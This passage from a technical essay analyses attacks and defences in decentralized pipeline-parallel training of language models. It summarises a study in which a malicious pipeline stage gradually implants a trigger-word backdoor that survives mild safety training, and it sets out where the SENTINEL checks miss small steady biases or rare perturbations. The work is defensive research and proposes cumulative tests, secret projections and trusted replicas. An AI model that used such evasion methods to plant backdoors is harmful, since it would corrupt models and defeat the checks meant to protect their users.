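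Kloft and Laskov tested their theory on real web traffic. An attacker with full control needed to replace at most 35 per cent of the detector's 250 stored points before it accepted an exploit it had previously rejected. They simulated the limited-share case with an attacker who supplied 5 per cent of the points, and the shift closely followed the formula.

The limit assumes that honest points keep the same average and that the detector accepts all of them. If the mean moves far enough, the detector starts rejecting honest points, and the attackers' share of the accepted points rises. Suppose three of a stage's eight workers are malicious. If the detector rejects one honest worker, the attackers' share rises to three sevenths and the limit rises from 0.6 to 0.75. If it rejects a second honest worker, the limit reaches 1.

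Kloft and Laskov propose restoring a safe version of the mean and no longer updating it if the detector rejects more than a set share of honest points. SENTINEL has no equivalent safeguard, because its measured false-positive rate excludes rejected messages.

In SWARM, faster workers get more batches, so the attacker's share of messages depends on the speed of its workers as well as their number. If two of eight workers are malicious and twice as fast as the others, they supply 40 per cent of the messages. With three such workers, the share is 55 per cent and the limit exceeds one radius.

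These figures show that an honest majority protects the running mean better than a long memory does, though they do not apply exactly to SENTINEL, which uses four distances and a fence with upper and lower limits. This matters for steering because verifiers replace the gradients of rejected batches with the running mean, so a bias in the mean can reach the weights directly.

### A backdoor from one pipeline stage

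Lu and colleagues attacked pipelines with sign-flipped activations and random gradients, which damaged the model but did not steer it toward any particular outcome. The study by Ersoy and colleagues is the closest evidence on steering.

The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters on conversations about finance. The pipeline had four stages of four layers each. The attacker controlled the second stage, where it could see neither the text nor the model's answers. Before the run, the attacker prepared a backdoored version of those four layers. During the run, it gradually moved its stage's weights toward that version.

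A separate safety model then rated the answers to harmful prompts. Without the attack, it rated about 80 per cent of them as safe. After the attack, it rated only 6 per cent as safe when the prompt contained the trigger word, although the validation loss on financial text had barely changed.

The backdoor also survived later safety training and still worked on more than 60 per cent of harmful prompts. That training was mild, with 500 steps at a tenth of the learning rate used for fine-tuning, so a stronger version might have removed more of the backdoor. When the attacker made the whole change at the start of the run instead of gradually, the attack was easier to see in the loss and the same safety training erased the backdoor.

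Nobody checked the messages between stages in these experiments. Ersoy and colleagues judged stealth by the validation loss alone and left defences to future work. The study shows that a worker in the middle of a pipeline can steer a model, but not that it could do so while passing statistical checks.

It is hard to predict how SENTINEL would have responded. The attacker's messages were the correct output of altered weights, so they probably drifted gradually. Each stage had only one worker, so a running mean for the second stage would have been based entirely on the attacker's messages. When the attacker supplies all the data (ν = 1), Kloft and Laskov's last limit disappears.

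A stage with several replicas would be harder to attack in this way. The other replicas would still use unaltered weights, so their activations would provide a comparison. To get the backdoor into every replica, the attacker would have to introduce it through the parameter gradients that the replicas average, and SENTINEL assumes that nobody tampers with that step.

The attacker must also know the starting model and which layers the stage contains. This is realistic for fine-tuning, where volunteers usually start from a public model. SENTINEL's experiments trained models from scratch, so an attacker would have had no finished model to use in preparing a backdoor.

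### SENTINEL's defence-aware attack

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested attackers who know how SENTINEL works. At each stage open to attack, a quarter of the workers were attackers. They kept their own running means, with the same decay rate as the verifier, and built their messages from an old running mean, a pull towards a preset target and random noise.

The checks caught every attacker and flagged no honest workers (an F1 of 100), whether the attackers falsified activations or gradients. The final losses were 3.835 and 3.818, about the same as without attackers.

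When the checks were off, however, the loss rose to about 7.78 in both cases, as high as when attackers replaced activations with ones or random numbers. This is because a message built from a running mean also contains almost nothing about the current text. The attackers knew about the defence, but they did not make small changes to correct messages, so their success rate is weak evidence of whether small perturbations could get through.

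Dolatabadi and colleagues attribute the result to the honest majority, because the attackers' messages make up only part of the verifier's running mean. Another possible explanation is that these messages lacked the normal variation between texts, which put them at an abnormal distance from the mean. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. The researchers also measured only the loss, which a successful steering attack would leave almost unchanged.

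The runs with added noise, which the checks missed entirely in the 1.2-billion-parameter model, come closer to testing small perturbations. But fresh noise has no preferred direction, so much of its effect cancels over time. A steady bias of the same size would not cancel, yet it might be just as hard to detect in a single message.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether small perturbations can steer training in a pipeline with checks. Such an experiment would need to add a constant bias to correct messages, vary the size of the bias, and measure both the loss and the behaviour the attacker wants. I think this kind of steering is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from the arithmetic and from results in data-parallel training.

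### Tracking each worker over time

A verifier could accumulate evidence over many steps, just as the attacker accumulates bias. A cumulative test averages each worker's deviations over those steps and compares the result with the other replicas' averages. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average of n deviations has a standard error of 1/√n, so a bias of 0.05 reaches three standard errors after 3,600 steps.

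That is slow, since SENTINEL's main runs last only 4,000 steps after the honest start. But the bias affects the stage's weights less than it affects the test, because the replicas average their contributions. With one attacker among eight replicas, the accumulated bias in the weights after 3,600 steps would be only about as large as the accumulated noise.

Cumulative tests could also help detect the reversed gradients that SENTINEL missed. Suppose the average gradient at one coordinate is 5 per cent of its standard deviation. Over many steps, an honest worker's gradients then average 0.05 standard deviations, while those of a worker who reverses every gradient average −0.05. This gap exceeds three standard errors after 900 steps. But reversing a random 1 per cent of the signs lowers the average only to 0.049, and a test at a single coordinate would need nine million steps to detect the difference.

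Defenses that rely on a worker's past behavior need workers to have fixed identities. Karimireddy and colleagues show that if different workers can be malicious in each round, their lower bound applies to every method, and they suggest registering participants in advance. In a network where anyone can leave and return under a new name, a worker's record starts again each time it rejoins.

The verifier would also have to keep the running means itself. A data-parallel worker can send a running mean of its gradients, but a pipeline worker has to send the current batch's activations because the next stage needs them. Storing a running mean of the activations and gradients each worker sends would take about 50 megabytes per worker at two bytes per number, which is manageable.

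Honest workers can have lasting biases too. One type of GPU may always round slightly differently from another, and in asynchronous training a slow worker may always use older weights. A sufficiently sensitive cumulative test would eventually flag these workers, so the organiser would have to decide how large a lasting difference to tolerate.

Averages also barely change when a worker alters its output only on rare inputs. If a worker shifts its output by one standard deviation on one text in a thousand, its average moves by 0.001 standard deviations. At 12 texts per step, that change would take 750,000 steps to reach three standard errors.

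### Secret random projections

For a cumulative test, the verifier must choose which directions to check in a message with 12.6 million entries. It could choose them at random, keep them secret and track each worker's average along them. An attacker who doesn't know the directions cannot ensure that its bias avoids them.

Suppose an attacker adds 0.05 standard deviations to every entry. If the entries are independent and average zero, this raises the norm by only about 0.1 per cent, well inside SENTINEL's fence. A random projection would typically shift by 0.05 standard deviations. With 100 projections, the combined evidence would reach three standard deviations after about 170 steps, and computing the projections would add roughly 0.5 per cent to the arithmetic in the stage's forward pass. With 10,000 projections, detection at that level would take about 17 steps, but the added arithmetic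 would rise to half that of the forward pass.

The method is much worse at detecting a bias confined to one direction. If the whole message shifts by only 0.05 standard deviations in that direction, a random projection typically captures less than a thousandth of the shift. The entries in real messages are also correlated, so some directions are much noisier than others.

The directions must stay secret, and they must stay the same long enough for a bias to build up. Every flag or ban gives attackers some information about the directions, so the verifier might have to replace them occasionally and start new averages. SENTINEL already uses random projections in its sliced Wasserstein distance, but Dolatabadi and colleagues do not present secrecy as part of the defence, and the distance does not keep the record of individual workers that a cumulative test needs.

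### Trusted replicas

An organiser could run one trusted replica of every stage, as Dolatabadi and colleagues recommend. With eight replicas, the organiser would have to control an eighth of the workers.

If the verifier computed its running mean only from the trusted replica's messages, attackers could no longer move the mean directly. They could still influence it by sending the replica false inputs, so the replica's batches would have to pass through trusted workers at every stage. The mean would also be noisier, because it would cover fewer texts. Protecting the mean would not by itself expose a small bias, because honest messages would be just as far from the mean as before.

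The trusted replica could do more by recomputing a random sample of the other workers' messages. Dolatabadi and colleagues reject sampling as too slow for the most damaging attacks, but gradual steering gives the organiser more time to respond. If the replica recomputes 1 per cent of messages and a worker falsifies all of its own, the replica has a 98 per cent chance of checking at least one false message within 400 steps. A worker that attacks less often takes longer to catch, but on average still sends only about 100 false messages before the replica checks one.

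Recomputing messages would also expose a worker with altered weights, as in the study by Ersoy and colleagues, as long as the replica uses its own copy of the weights. For seven untrusted replicas, recomputing 1 per cent of the messages would take about 7 per cent of the trusted worker's time.

The comparison has to be precise. If differences between machines change every entry by about 1 per cent of its standard deviation, the rounding error in a message has a norm of about 35 standard deviations. A bias of 0.05 standard deviations in every entry has a norm of 177 and would be detectable, but a bias of 0.05 along a single direction would be too small to distinguish from the rounding error. To catch it, the organiser would need matching hardware or an exact reproduction of the worker's arithmetic.
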